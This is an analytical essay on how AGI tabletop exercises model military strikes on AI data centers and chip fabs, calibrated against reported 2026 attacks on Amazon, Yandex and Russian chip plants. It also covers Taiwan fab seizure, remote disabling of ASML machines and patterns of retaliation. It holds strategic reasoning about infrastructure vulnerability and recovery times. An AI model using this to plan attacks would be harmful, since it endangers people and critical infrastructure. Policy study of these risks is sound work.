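| Runner-up destroys 60 of the leader's units | 10 | 30 | Runner-up, 3 to 1 |
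| Leader then destroys 20 of the runner-up's | 10 | 10 | Even |
| Each side loses 60 percent | 28 | 12 | Leader, 2.3 to 1 |

If each side loses 60 percent of its compute, the world loses as much as it does in the one-sided attack, but the leader stays just as far ahead. A runner-up who only wants to win gains nothing from this, though one who also fears an AI catastrophe, as China's leaders did in Optimal China, might still be pleased that everyone has slowed down.

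New chips can quickly undo a one-sided attack. If the leader has 10 units left and receives all 4 units produced each month, it catches up with the runner-up's 30 in five months. If it receives 3 and the runner-up 1, it needs ten months. If the runner-up gets all 4, the leader never catches up. A successful strike on data centers therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. A player who plans the strike but not what to do about the chip plants may gain only a few months.

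An attacker who wants to stop one developer from dominating could easily end up helping another, because an owner whose data centers survive can benefit from an exchange of strikes it took no part in. In Optimal China, AIs in OpenAI's data centers started as a fifth of the world's AI population and at one point made up a little over half. If OpenAI had 20 of the world's 100 units of computing capacity and missiles destroyed 60 units belonging to others, its share would rise to half without it adding any chips. Nobody who was there has said that this happened, and OpenAI might have grown by other means.

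### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centers give some idea of how long a real data center stays out of action after an attack. On March 1, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, reported that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day Amazon acknowledged that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates, and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and in some cases the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

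Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centers up to 100 kilometers apart. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing one data center would be "relatively unimportant" to Amazon's operations. But the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard backup plans failed because they relied on the zones not all breaking down together.

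Separate zones protect well against accidents such as fires and power cuts, which usually strike one place at a time, but less well against an enemy who can attack several zones on the same day. The same problem arises in the ten-site example, where a shared weakness made total loss ten times as likely.

The outages affected banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region, but they stayed fairly local, unlike some of Amazon's past software failures, which disrupted services worldwide. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could move their systems to another region. On March 2, the software company Red Hat told its customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to its running incident log, *AWS Outage* (2026).

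Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, according to TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026), but warned that recovery could be prolonged. It then stopped giving a timeline. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* describes a storage service that had improved at accepting new data but still couldn't reliably return existing data. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went offline.

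On September 15, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon told customers that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would give an update "in the coming months". Customers in Bahrain would hear more in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, though Amazon didn't say how many hadn't.

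Nearly all of this comes from Amazon's own notices. Amazon has good reasons to play down an outage, and its first notice didn't mention drones. But it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a permanent loss of its customers' data, so the September notice is probably reliable about the damage. The notices don't include how many drones missed or were shot down, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

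An outage of more than six months could fit inside a single two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, but it would have lasted through most of Optimal China, which began about nine months before superintelligence. A referee who had read only Amazon's first estimate might have put the data centers back in service within days.

The war may have prolonged the outage as much as the damage did. Iran kept threatening and attacking sites in the region, and a company has little reason to install expensive new equipment while missiles can still reach it. Amazon hasn't explained how much of the delay the fighting caused. Repairs might go much faster after a single strike followed by a ceasefire.

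### Later attacks, and claims of attacks

News reports in March described Iran's strikes as possibly the first deliberate air attacks on data centers. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that they are "believed to be" the first in any conflict. Ukraine may have attacked one earlier. Its drone forces struck a data center in Prymorsk that they said supported the Russian army, and Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders' Data Center and Airbase* (2026) includes a picture, dated February 2026, of the damaged building. Iran could still have been the first to strike commercial data centers.

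Iran's later claims are harder to assess. In April its Revolutionary Guards announced hits on an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Dubai denied the first claim. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecom company that works with Amazon, according to *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* (Tom's Hardware). *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reports that in July the Guards claimed to have "destroyed" Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and that neither Amazon nor officials in Bahrain or the United States had responded. If the missiles hit, they may have had little effect, because Amazon's Bahrain region had already gone offline in April.

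An attacker in a real war can be wrong about what it has destroyed, whereas in most games the referee announces the result and everyone believes it. A government that had fired on a rival's AI project would have to study satellite pictures and intercepted messages to find out whether the project had stopped, and the rival might hide the evidence. The government might attack again after a strike that had already worked, or lose the race to a project it wrongly believed it had stopped.

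The attacks in Ukraine and Russia hit targets more closely tied to AI. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The three sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Days later Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

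Yandex had few other sites to fall back on. It operated five data centers in Russia, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*, an article about an earlier accident in which a substation failure cut power to one site. After power returned in mid-afternoon, Yandex restored its main services in about seven hours and everything else by midnight.

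Explosives do more lasting harm. On October 19 a Russian ballistic missile hit a data center belonging to Datagroup, a Ukrainian telecom company, and destroyed its equipment and infrastructure. The company says it can't restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). A referee who rules only that an attack has knocked a data center offline could therefore mean anything from an evening's interruption to the permanent loss of the site.

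### From cloud sites to AI campuses

None of these attacks shows whether a strike can delay AGI. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to find out what part such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, on Amazon's cloud, but it isn't known whether the attacks interrupted that work. Martin expects the strikes on Yandex to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind.

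The sites were also small. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council had a combined data center capacity of about 2.0 gigawatts in March, according to Business Insider figures cited in *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. A single large AI campus can use half that much. Yandex's newest site, in Kaluga, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, and two days of strikes knocked out only parts of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. A referee should hesitate to rule that one salvo would destroy a campus with sixteen times that capacity, although capacity is a poor guide to how much ground a campus covers.

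Geography would make an attack on an American AI campus harder. Iran could reach the Gulf with drones, and Ukraine borders Russia, but China would have to fire across an ocean or smuggle weapons into the United States. Amazon's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep intruders out, and most American data centers probably rely on similar measures. Their main protection from missiles is distance and the threat of retaliation.

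Ukraine's strikes on Yandex show that a nuclear arsenal doesn't always deter attacks on data centers. But Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, and Russia had already hit Ukrainian data centers, so R in the expected-value test, the added harm Ukraine could expect from retaliation, was probably small. For China or the United States in peacetime, R would be enormous, because the same strike could start a war between two nuclear powers.

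Amazon's customers also had an easier time moving than an AGI project would. A bank can run its software on ordinary servers in Frankfurt and may need only a few. A training run might need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips with very fast connections between them, and few places in the world have that many to spare. Most ordinary customers coped in the Amazon case, so referees who used it as a guide might underestimate how badly a strike would disrupt training.

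Yandex may be a better guide to what China would lose. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy new Nvidia chips, and American export controls also limit what China can buy. A country with a small supply of new chips takes longer to replace each one it loses. If the United States gets 3 units a month and China gets 1, and each loses 15, the United States needs five months to recover and China needs fifteen. An even exchange could therefore leave a runner-up with poor access to chips in a worse position than before, unless the fighting also cut the American supply from Taiwan.

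Strikes can also prevent data centers from being built. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but more than a year after the announcement it had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The Emirates are now considering putting data centers underground. It isn't clear that the drones caused the delay. If they did, Iran delayed about a gigawatt of future AI capacity, more than it can have destroyed in Amazon's buildings. But OpenAI can put its chips elsewhere, so the Emirates may lose much more from the delay than OpenAI does.

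### How dispersal and spare capacity change the effect

AI compute can be concentrated because a few companies own it, a few projects use it or it sits in a few places, but only concentration in a few places makes it easy to destroy. The five companies that own most of the traceable compute keep it at many sites. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, worries that Northern Virginia has more data centers packed together than anywhere else on Earth. Many of them run websites and office software rather than train AI, however, and the largest AI campus is in Tennessee. Balents also says the Pentagon's next cloud contract is meant to spread computing out rather than rely on a handful of fixed facilities.

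Spare capacity also matters, and a country usually has more of it than its leading project does. Suppose 20 of the leading country's 70 units work on AGI, while the other 50 run chatbots, recommend videos and do everything else. An attack that destroys the 20 stops the project, but the government or the owners could move it to 20 of the remaining 50. The move would delay the project and leave less capacity for other services. To keep the project below its original 20 units, the attacker would have to destroy more than 50 of the country's 70.

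Moving a project that size is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Chips from different makers need different software, and chips that serve chatbots may lack the connections needed for training. Owners might refuse to give up their chips without a legal order or a lot of money. There may also be few idle chips. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells Amazon's services, says people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity is. He benefits when customers buy early, but a shortage would explain why Amazon is spending $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure. That would pay for about seven gigawatts at the typical cost of an AI campus in Epoch AI's data.

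Even when chips are scarce, they can be reassigned, since a busy chip can stop one job and start another. Other users would lose computing capacity so that the project could recover, and a government at war would probably be willing to take it from them. No public account of the games describes a team reassigning chips after losing its data centers, though a referee with only two minutes to think might not suggest it.

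Copying a model is far easier than replacing its chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. If a developer keeps a copy in another building, the model survives a strike on the data center where it was trained. Copies protected Amazon's customers in the same way. The data that Amazon declared unrecoverable had existed only in Bahrain or in one Emirati zone.

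If the developer also sends a copy of the model elsewhere every few hours during training, it loses only a few hours of progress in an attack, plus the time needed to restart. Losing chips causes a longer delay. If a strike destroyed half of them, a run with 60 days left would take about 120 days, a delay of about two months.

A saved model still needs chips to run on. In the AI Futures game, the number of AIs depends on compute, so a developer that kept every copy of its model but lost 90 percent of its chips would still have its best AI researcher but could run only a tenth as many instances of it. Keeping copies in many places protects a model from bombs, but each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal it. Players of Intelligence Rising mostly had to worry about theft.

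Training across several sites can protect a project or make it more fragile, depending on how closely the sites must coordinate. If they all have to stay synchronized, losing one can halt the run until engineers reconfigure it. If each site can train alone for a while and share its results later, losing one of ten equal sites slows training by about a tenth. Training this way usually makes less progress with the same amount of computing, so a developer in a close race may choose the faster, more fragile design until it has reason to expect an attack.

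## Attacks on chip plants: game results and evidence from real stoppages

No published account of an AGI exercise describes anyone deliberately bombing a chip plant. Players who targeted these plants captured them or cut off their exports. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Chinese troops took over TSMC's plants in around a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games. In their account, this set American and other Western AI companies back significantly, because they could then get chips only from plants outside Taiwan. China gained only in some of these games, when it managed to restart the plants.

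A runner-up that is short of chips has reason to want a working fab, but an invasion could easily wreck one by accident. The facilitators don't say how they decided whether the plants survived the fighting. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also assume that the fabs survive, but concede that they might not.

### Four ways to lose a fab

Players and referees can call any of these events a disruption to the chip supply, but the results are very different:

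| What happens | Who gets new chips from the fab | How soon supply could return |
|---|---|---|
| China seizes it | China, if it can run the fab | When China restarts the fab or gives it up |
| China blockades its exports | Nobody abroad, though the fab may keep producing | Soon after the blockade ends, if it was short |
| Someone destroys it | Nobody | After years of rebuilding |
| Its owner disables it | Nobody | After days or years, depending on the method |

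Intelligence Rising tends not to distinguish between a seizure, a blockade and an explosion. Its rules give each team one score for AI research capacity, which covers researchers, data and compute together, so a referee may lower an American team's score by the same amount after any of the three. The designers later added a compute mechanism that could separate them, but the facilitators haven't described how it works.

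A blockade takes less force than an invasion. In the facilitators' example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows American AI research. The American response makes the world less stable, but the two sides contain the escalation.

A blockade lasting more than three months could halt production at Taiwan's chip plants because some of the chemicals and gases they use have expiry dates, according to a 2023 tabletop exercise described by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. A retired admiral organized the exercise with several Taiwanese think tanks. Energy shortages could also stop the plants. The exercise forecast that if the fighting spared TSMC's capacity, customers would return for the most advanced chips once production resumed, because Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of them. Buyers of older types would find other suppliers.

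The effect of a blockade therefore depends heavily on its length. Finished chips might be waiting on the island after six weeks, but by six months the fabs might be idle and their chemicals spoiled. A referee who rules only that exports have stopped hasn't specified which of these conditions applies.

The most precisely described outage in any of these games comes from one that wasn't about AGI. In April 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had 30 people from government, industry and civil society play the United States, China and Taiwan online. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) explains that the designers wanted to know how China might gain control over Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war. The game opened in an imagined January 2025. After a political crisis over Taiwan, three TSMC plants stopped because the code they used to make advanced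 chips was corrupted, and nobody knew whether a software fault or a cyberattack was the cause. The plants made nothing for two months, which caused a worldwide shortage.

The designers wrote this shutdown into the scenario, so it doesn't show that a player could have caused one. Its two-month length is an estimate, by people who had studied the industry, of how long a bad software problem might last. When a computer virus spread through TSMC's fabs in August 2018, the company had its machines running again in about three days. But a virus that crashes machines is easy to notice. Engineers who suspected that someone had altered the manufacturing code would have to check all of it before they trusted the chips, so a two-month shutdown is plausible.

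### Why a lost fab takes months to matter

Shutting a fab does not affect the chips already in data centers, and it takes months to affect deliveries of new ones. Suppose a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a fab makes chips, spends four months in the plant, packaging and testing the chips takes two more, and building and installing the servers takes another two. Real times vary, but these are reasonable round numbers. A missile that destroys the fab also destroys four months' worth of unfinished wafers. Chips that have already left the fab keep reaching data centers for another four months, and then deliveries stop.

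The effect on a short crisis is small. Take again a world with 100 units of compute and 4 new units a month, in which someone will reach superintelligence after nine months:

| When every fab stops | Compute after nine months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 136 | None |
| At the start | 116 | 15% |
| After three months | 128 | 6% |
| After five months or later | 136 | None |

Even these figures are too high for an attack on Taiwan alone, because fabs elsewhere would keep some deliveries going. A game as short as Optimal China therefore leaves almost no time for the loss of a fab to decide the race. A player who attacked a fab halfway through would risk a war and gain nothing from it before the game ended.

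The same attack would have a much larger effect over two years, the length of one turn in Intelligence Rising. It would leave the world with 116 units instead of 196, a reduction of 41 percent, so the facilitators reasonably treated the seizure of TSMC as a serious setback.

A blockade could affect foreign data centers sooner than destroying a fab would. Most AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, so chips waiting for that step couldn't leave the island. In the example, deliveries abroad would stop after two months instead of four.

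The delay also slows recovery. If the plants in the CNAS scenario could finish the wafers they had been working on, data centers would miss two months of deliveries. If the corrupted code had ruined those wafers, TSMC would have to start again with blank silicon, and its plants would ship nothing for six months, two for the halt and four to make new wafers. A referee who announces that a fab is back online should probably add that its customers don't have new chips yet.

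### How long real fabs have stopped

Companies have published good figures for accidents and earthquakes. In March 2021, a fire burned about 600 square meters of a fab in Naka, Japan, and damaged more than 20 machines. The fab's owner, Renesas, which makes chips for cars, restarted production after four weeks with help from people sent by carmakers and equipment suppliers, but it took 14 weeks to get back to full capacity.

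Earthquakes have interrupted TSMC's production for much less time. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years, the company had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some unfinished wafers and estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion, a little under $100 million. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, much closer to its fabs in Tainan, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. TSMC has prepared for earthquakes for decades, and neither earthquake damaged its plants the way an explosion would.

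The best evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Kremniy El, a plant in the Russian city of Bryansk that makes chips for missiles. Ukraine has attacked it repeatedly, and even light damage has stopped it. In October 2024, two drones damaged only the front and windows of a production building, according to sources cited in UNN's *One of the largest military microelectronics plants in Russia suspends operations*, but the plant still suspended work. Its director said he was having trouble buying spare parts for the production equipment and the power supply. Three months later, six drones halted the plant again by disrupting its power supply and assembly lines, according to a statement from its press service quoted in The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025).

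The plant's management hasn't said when production restarted after either attack. Drones hit the plant again in late April 2025, in what Apostrophe (2025) counted as the fifth attack since the full-scale invasion began. Ukraine presumably believed by then that the plant was working again, or soon would be. A government that wants to keep a fab shut may have to keep attacking it, whereas players in a tabletop exercise usually spend resources on an attack only once.

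On March 10, 2026, Ukraine struck the Kremniy El chip plant in Bryansk with cruise missiles. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* reports that volunteer analysts studying satellite images concluded that at least five missiles had hit one of the main production buildings. Parts of the roof were gone, and the floors inside had probably collapsed or burned. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that production would stop for about six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). The General Staff has an interest in making the attack sound effective, but its estimate is plausible when compared with the Renesas fire. It also reported that the fire in the main building covered about 1,000 square meters, and Kremniy El was under sanctions, while Renesas had help from its suppliers.

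About four weeks after the strike, pro-Ukrainian partisans said that repairs were under way and production was still halted, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*. Ukraine attacked the plant again on July 7, about two months before the end of the six-month stoppage the General Staff had estimated. 24 Канал's *Горит ВПК России* (2026) covered that attack but didn't mention whether the plant had restarted. The General Staff's estimate was too long if it had; otherwise, Ukraine may have wanted to undo the repairs.

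The March attack also killed people the plant would need for its recovery. The regional governor reported six dead and 42 injured, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Six killed and 42 injured in Ukrainian missile strike* (2026). Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* notes that the missiles hit during a shift change and that residents' unconfirmed estimates range from 17 to 200 dead workers. Intelligence Rising, by contrast, represents an attack on a fab as slower research and perhaps a less stable world.

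Less is known about a semiconductor plant in Voronezh that Ukraine hit in June 2026. Satellite images show damage to at least two buildings, according to 24 Канал's *Нападение на завод по производству электроники для ракет в Воронеже* (2026). TechNews' *烏克蘭精確攻擊俄羅斯半導體工廠* (2026) reports that the attack badly damaged the main production building and that resuming work would be difficult.

| Stoppage | Cause | Time to recover | Evidence |
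|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2018 | Computer virus | About three days | Company's statements |
| TSMC, 2024 | Earthquake | Three days | Company's statements |
| Renesas, 2021 | Fire | Four weeks to restart, 14 to reach full capacity | Company's statements |
| Kremniy El, 2024 and 2025 | Drones | Unknown | Plant confirmed that it had stopped |
| Kremniy El, March 2026 | Cruise missiles | At least four weeks, perhaps six months | Partisans and Ukraine's General Staff |
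| Voronezh, 2026 | Cruise missiles | Unknown | Satellite images and press reports |

### Why an advanced fab would take longer to replace

Staff at Kremniy El say they still work with Soviet-era machinery, according to Frontliner. A leading-edge fab depends on equipment that is much more precise and harder to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on wafers. Smoke or dust can also ruin a clean room that the fire never reached. A missile that closes a plant like Kremniy El for six months could close a TSMC fab for much longer.

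Construction times give an idea of how much longer. TSMC usually needs about two years to go from breaking ground to production in Taiwan, but its first fab in Arizona took nearly five, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The company's latest plans fit the shorter figure. A new fab in Tainan should start making 3-nanometer chips in the first half of 2028, Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October. ("3-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.)

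The machines account for much of that time. Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab in 2025, but the company doesn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. An attack that damaged the roof but left the machines usable would therefore delay production far less than one that destroyed the machines.

Two years is a fair estimate for replacing a single fab in peacetime. It is probably too short after a war in which Taiwan lost several fabs, because every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines at once. Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC has half of the world's ASML machines, and ASML couldn't quickly make that many again.

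TSMC, by contrast, has many fabs in several cities and can shift work between them. Evertiq reports that TSMC is already converting some 5-nanometer capacity to 3-nanometer production because demand is high. Losing one building would hurt TSMC much less than losing its main building hurt Kremniy El. Referees could reasonably treat a strike on one Taiwanese fab as a nuisance and the loss of all of Taiwan's fabs as a setback of several years.

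### Could China run a captured fab?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had a motive to say this, since it might discourage an invader, but people outside the company broadly agree. Yadav and Reason think China could use the plants only if TSMC and ASML engineers were available and willing to work, and if materials kept arriving. They write that ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day without someone overseeing them.

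A captured fab could run out of materials within months. CNAS's model of the industry gave particular weight to ASML and to Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that fabs use to print patterns. If Japan stopped selling photoresists, the captor would have to rely on stockpiles, some of which expire. The three-month limit from the Taiwanese exercise may therefore apply to an occupied fab about as well as to a blockaded one. China has its own chip and chemical industries and could presumably replace some of the missing materials, perhaps with lower-quality results.

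Kremniy El's history can support either side of this argument, because the plant had trouble getting spare parts even for old equipment but evidently recovered from several attacks under heavy sanctions. Sanctions might also weaken with time. Yadav and Reason expect other countries to impose them after an invasion but doubt that those countries would maintain them, because of the damage to their own economies.

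China would also need chip designs that TSMC's plants could make. GeekRadar, a technology site, points out in *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) that a customer has to qualify its designs on a new production line before it can rely on the chips. Chinese companies would need time to adapt their own designs to TSMC's process. They could avoid this delay by continuing to make Nvidia's chips, if the masks that carry those chips' patterns survived in the plants.

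If all this went fairly well and China restarted a fab after a year, the first new chips would be in use 20 months after the invasion, because it takes eight months to get from blank wafer to working server. That fits inside one turn of Intelligence Rising, so the games in which China benefited aren't absurd, though they assume a smooth restart. In a nine-month crisis, capturing a fab would give China only the finished chips in the fab's warehouses.

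Capturing the fabs could still help China by keeping their output from American companies. China's own chipmakers are behind TSMC but would continue producing chips. Yadav and Reason estimate that training an advanced model on chips from older production lines would cost at most 10 to 20 times as much. A government might pay that if it believed the race would decide its future. But in a short race, the delay in deliveries limits this benefit too.

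### Would Taiwan wreck its own fabs?

In 2021 political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China would then know it couldn't capture them intact. If China invaded anyway, Taiwan could destroy the plants and at least deny China the chips.

Yadav and Reason consider this threat weak. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and the Communist Party presents reunification as the end of a century of humiliation by foreign powers. Losing the fabs would be a minor disappointment by comparison. Destroying them would also ruin Taiwan's own economy, perhaps while Taiwan still hoped to win. And if Washington advised this, Taiwan's leaders might take it as a sign not to expect much military help.

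The threat to blow up Taiwan's fabs works even less well in an AGI race, because it can deter only an invader who wants the chips. A runner-up that invades to slow down American AI achieves its goal if Taiwan carries out the threat.

Yadav and Reason consider quiet sabotage more credible, though still a last resort. Impairing a few essential machines would be easier for Taiwan to order than demolishing whole buildings, because it destroys less. But a secret plan can't deter anyone, and if China knew of the plan, it would try to seize the machines before Taiwan could damage them.

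The companies may not need anyone on site to disable the machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. It isn't known how long a machine disabled this way would stay unusable, or whether Chinese engineers could get around it. If ASML could later reverse the shutdown, Taiwan could deny China the use of the plants without giving them up permanently, and a threat to do so would be more credible than a threat to blow them up.

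Yadav and Reason also consider the possibility of evacuating the engineers who know how to run the plants. They think it unlikely, because somebody would have to work out in advance which engineers were irreplaceable and get them out of Taiwan during an invasion. The engineers would also have to be willing to return if Taiwan held out.

Players of Intelligence Rising can't easily test this because nobody plays Taiwan or TSMC. In the early unstructured games, the designers tried adding other teams and found that those with no advanced AI research and no power to regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. That seems right for most countries, but a Taiwanese team could have decided whether China captured working fabs or useless ones. CNAS did include a Taiwanese team. Without one, a seizure may look more profitable than it would be unless the facilitator remembers that the owners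 might disable the plants.

### How much Arizona could replace

When China seized Taiwan's fabs, the American teams' position depended on what TSMC could make in the United States. The games assumed that its Arizona site would start production in 2026 or 2027. In their preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that this was too optimistic, because TSMC's plans had slipped and production might not start until 2028.

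The games' assumptions were too pessimistic about the first fab and about right on the second. The first fab was running more than a year earlier than assumed, and it produces usable chips at about the same rate as TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. But it makes 4-nanometer chips, the generation Nvidia used for its Blackwell AI chips, while TSMC's plants in Taiwan now make newer generations.

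Newer generations of chips have taken longer to reach Arizona. TSMC (2022) planned to start making 3-nanometer chips in its second fab there in 2026, but that date has slipped to 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, dates the start of machine installation to the last quarter of 2026 in that fab and September 2027 in the third. TSMC expects the third fab to be in volume production by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, but did not say when production there would start.

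If Taiwan's fabs stopped today, American AI companies would have one working TSMC plant in the United States, plus whatever they could get from other chipmakers. They would have to share that plant with customers such as Apple, which says it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. In a crisis, a government could reassign that capacity to AI chips, but the first of them would take months to reach a data center. A game set in 2030 could reasonably give the American side much more chipmaking capacity.

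Packaging may be the more serious gap. An AI processor is of little use until a packaging plant joins it to fast memory, and TSMC only started building its first such plant in Arizona in 2026. It hopes to offer packaging there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until then, unless another company can package them, processors made in Phoenix may have to go to Taiwan, and a blockade would stop them from coming back.

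## How the attacked side retaliated

Only one public account of an AGI exercise describes how the victim responded to an open attack on its AI project. In an online session of Intelligence Rising, China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons. The participants' account is good evidence of what happened in that game, but weaker evidence of how a state would respond to the bombing of a data center, because China used military force against researchers rather than computers.

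The player who described missile strikes on data centers in the AI Futures Project's game didn't mention a response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say whether the United States fought back when Chinese troops seized TSMC's fabs. The remaining evidence on retaliation comes from games with other provocations, such as a theft of research, a broken agreement or a cyberattack on public services.

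| Response | After an attack on compute | After other hostile acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in kind on compute | None on record | **Discussed:** disabling computers that a rogue AI had taken over (RAND) |
| Wider conventional war | None on record | **Played:** after broken agreements (Intelligence Rising). **Discussed:** action against China around Taiwan (RAND) |
| Cyberattack | None on record | **Played:** after thefts of research and broken agreements (Intelligence Rising) |
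| Nuclear use | **Played:** once, after the attack on Alphabet's staff and servers | **Played:** in a few games, causes unstated (Intelligence Rising) |
| Faster deployment of AI | Facilitators' general impression of wars that cost data centers, with no game described | **Discussed:** building AI defenses sooner (RAND) |
| Negotiation | None on record | **Played:** hurried talks after a late theft (Intelligence Rising) |
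| No response | None on record | **Played:** after a late theft (Intelligence Rising) |

### From a contained blockade to nuclear war

The mildest recorded exchange followed the blockade of Taiwan's chip exports. The United States responded, and the two sides then contained the escalation. The facilitators don't say what the response was or how many blockades ended this way. They recall that the early uses of armed force included naval blockades of China, and that such force was important but seldom changed the course of the game. They don't connect these blockades to the one of Taiwan, though blockading China would be an obvious response to it.

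A blockade is probably easier to contain than a missile strike. The navy can lift it, nobody has to rebuild anything, and in these games it tended to come early enough that both sides still had years of play to lose. The fighting and hacking over broken agreements had none of these advantages. They came in the closing minutes, when the last-turn effect means that hitting back has almost no consequences. Depending on the game, players mobilized troops, used autonomous weapons or, in a few cases, launched nuclear attacks. The facilitators don't explain what led to the nuclear attacks.

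In the session with the attack on Alphabet, China had used part of its cyber power to try to block an American military response. If that worked against conventional forces, it may have left the American team with little to use except nuclear weapons. The participants' account doesn't settle this, and it covers only one game, played in a hurry. Still, an attacker who disables a victim's milder options can't assume that the victim will do nothing.

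The facilitators find cyberattacks the least surprising form of retaliation. They write that players can expect late cyber operations "as a response to the unilateral pursuit of RTAI" (radically transformative AI). By that account, a team can provoke cyberattacks just by racing ahead, even if it hasn't attacked anyone. A team that had just lost its data centers to missiles would presumably retaliate with cyberattacks too, but nobody has described a team doing so.

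Surprisingly, no player is known to have answered an attack on compute by destroying the attacker's compute. In theory, such retaliation should be common. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the model's equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation in some games of this kind, but it made the race in this model less stable. The model has no human players, so it can show which strategies its assumed payoffs reward but not what a president would do.

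Real wars provide better evidence than the games that data centers can be targets of retaliation. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran, and Ukraine hit Yandex after Russia struck Ukrainian data centers. The games may lack such cases partly because the attacker is usually the runner-up. A runner-up has less compute to lose, and a victim that wants to hurt it has other, more valuable targets.

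### Why fighting never improved the ending

The facilitators' firmest conclusion about war is that it never improved the chance that someone deploys radically transformative AI safely. They attribute this to the loss of data centers, researchers and safety research, and to the pressure to deploy hastily.

Losing data centers leaves a team with less compute for testing its AI as well as for training it. The attack may also destroy safety research that exists nowhere else, because teams keep some of this work secret to avoid revealing how capable their AI is. A team that expects another missile may prefer to use an unfinished AI immediately rather than risk losing it.

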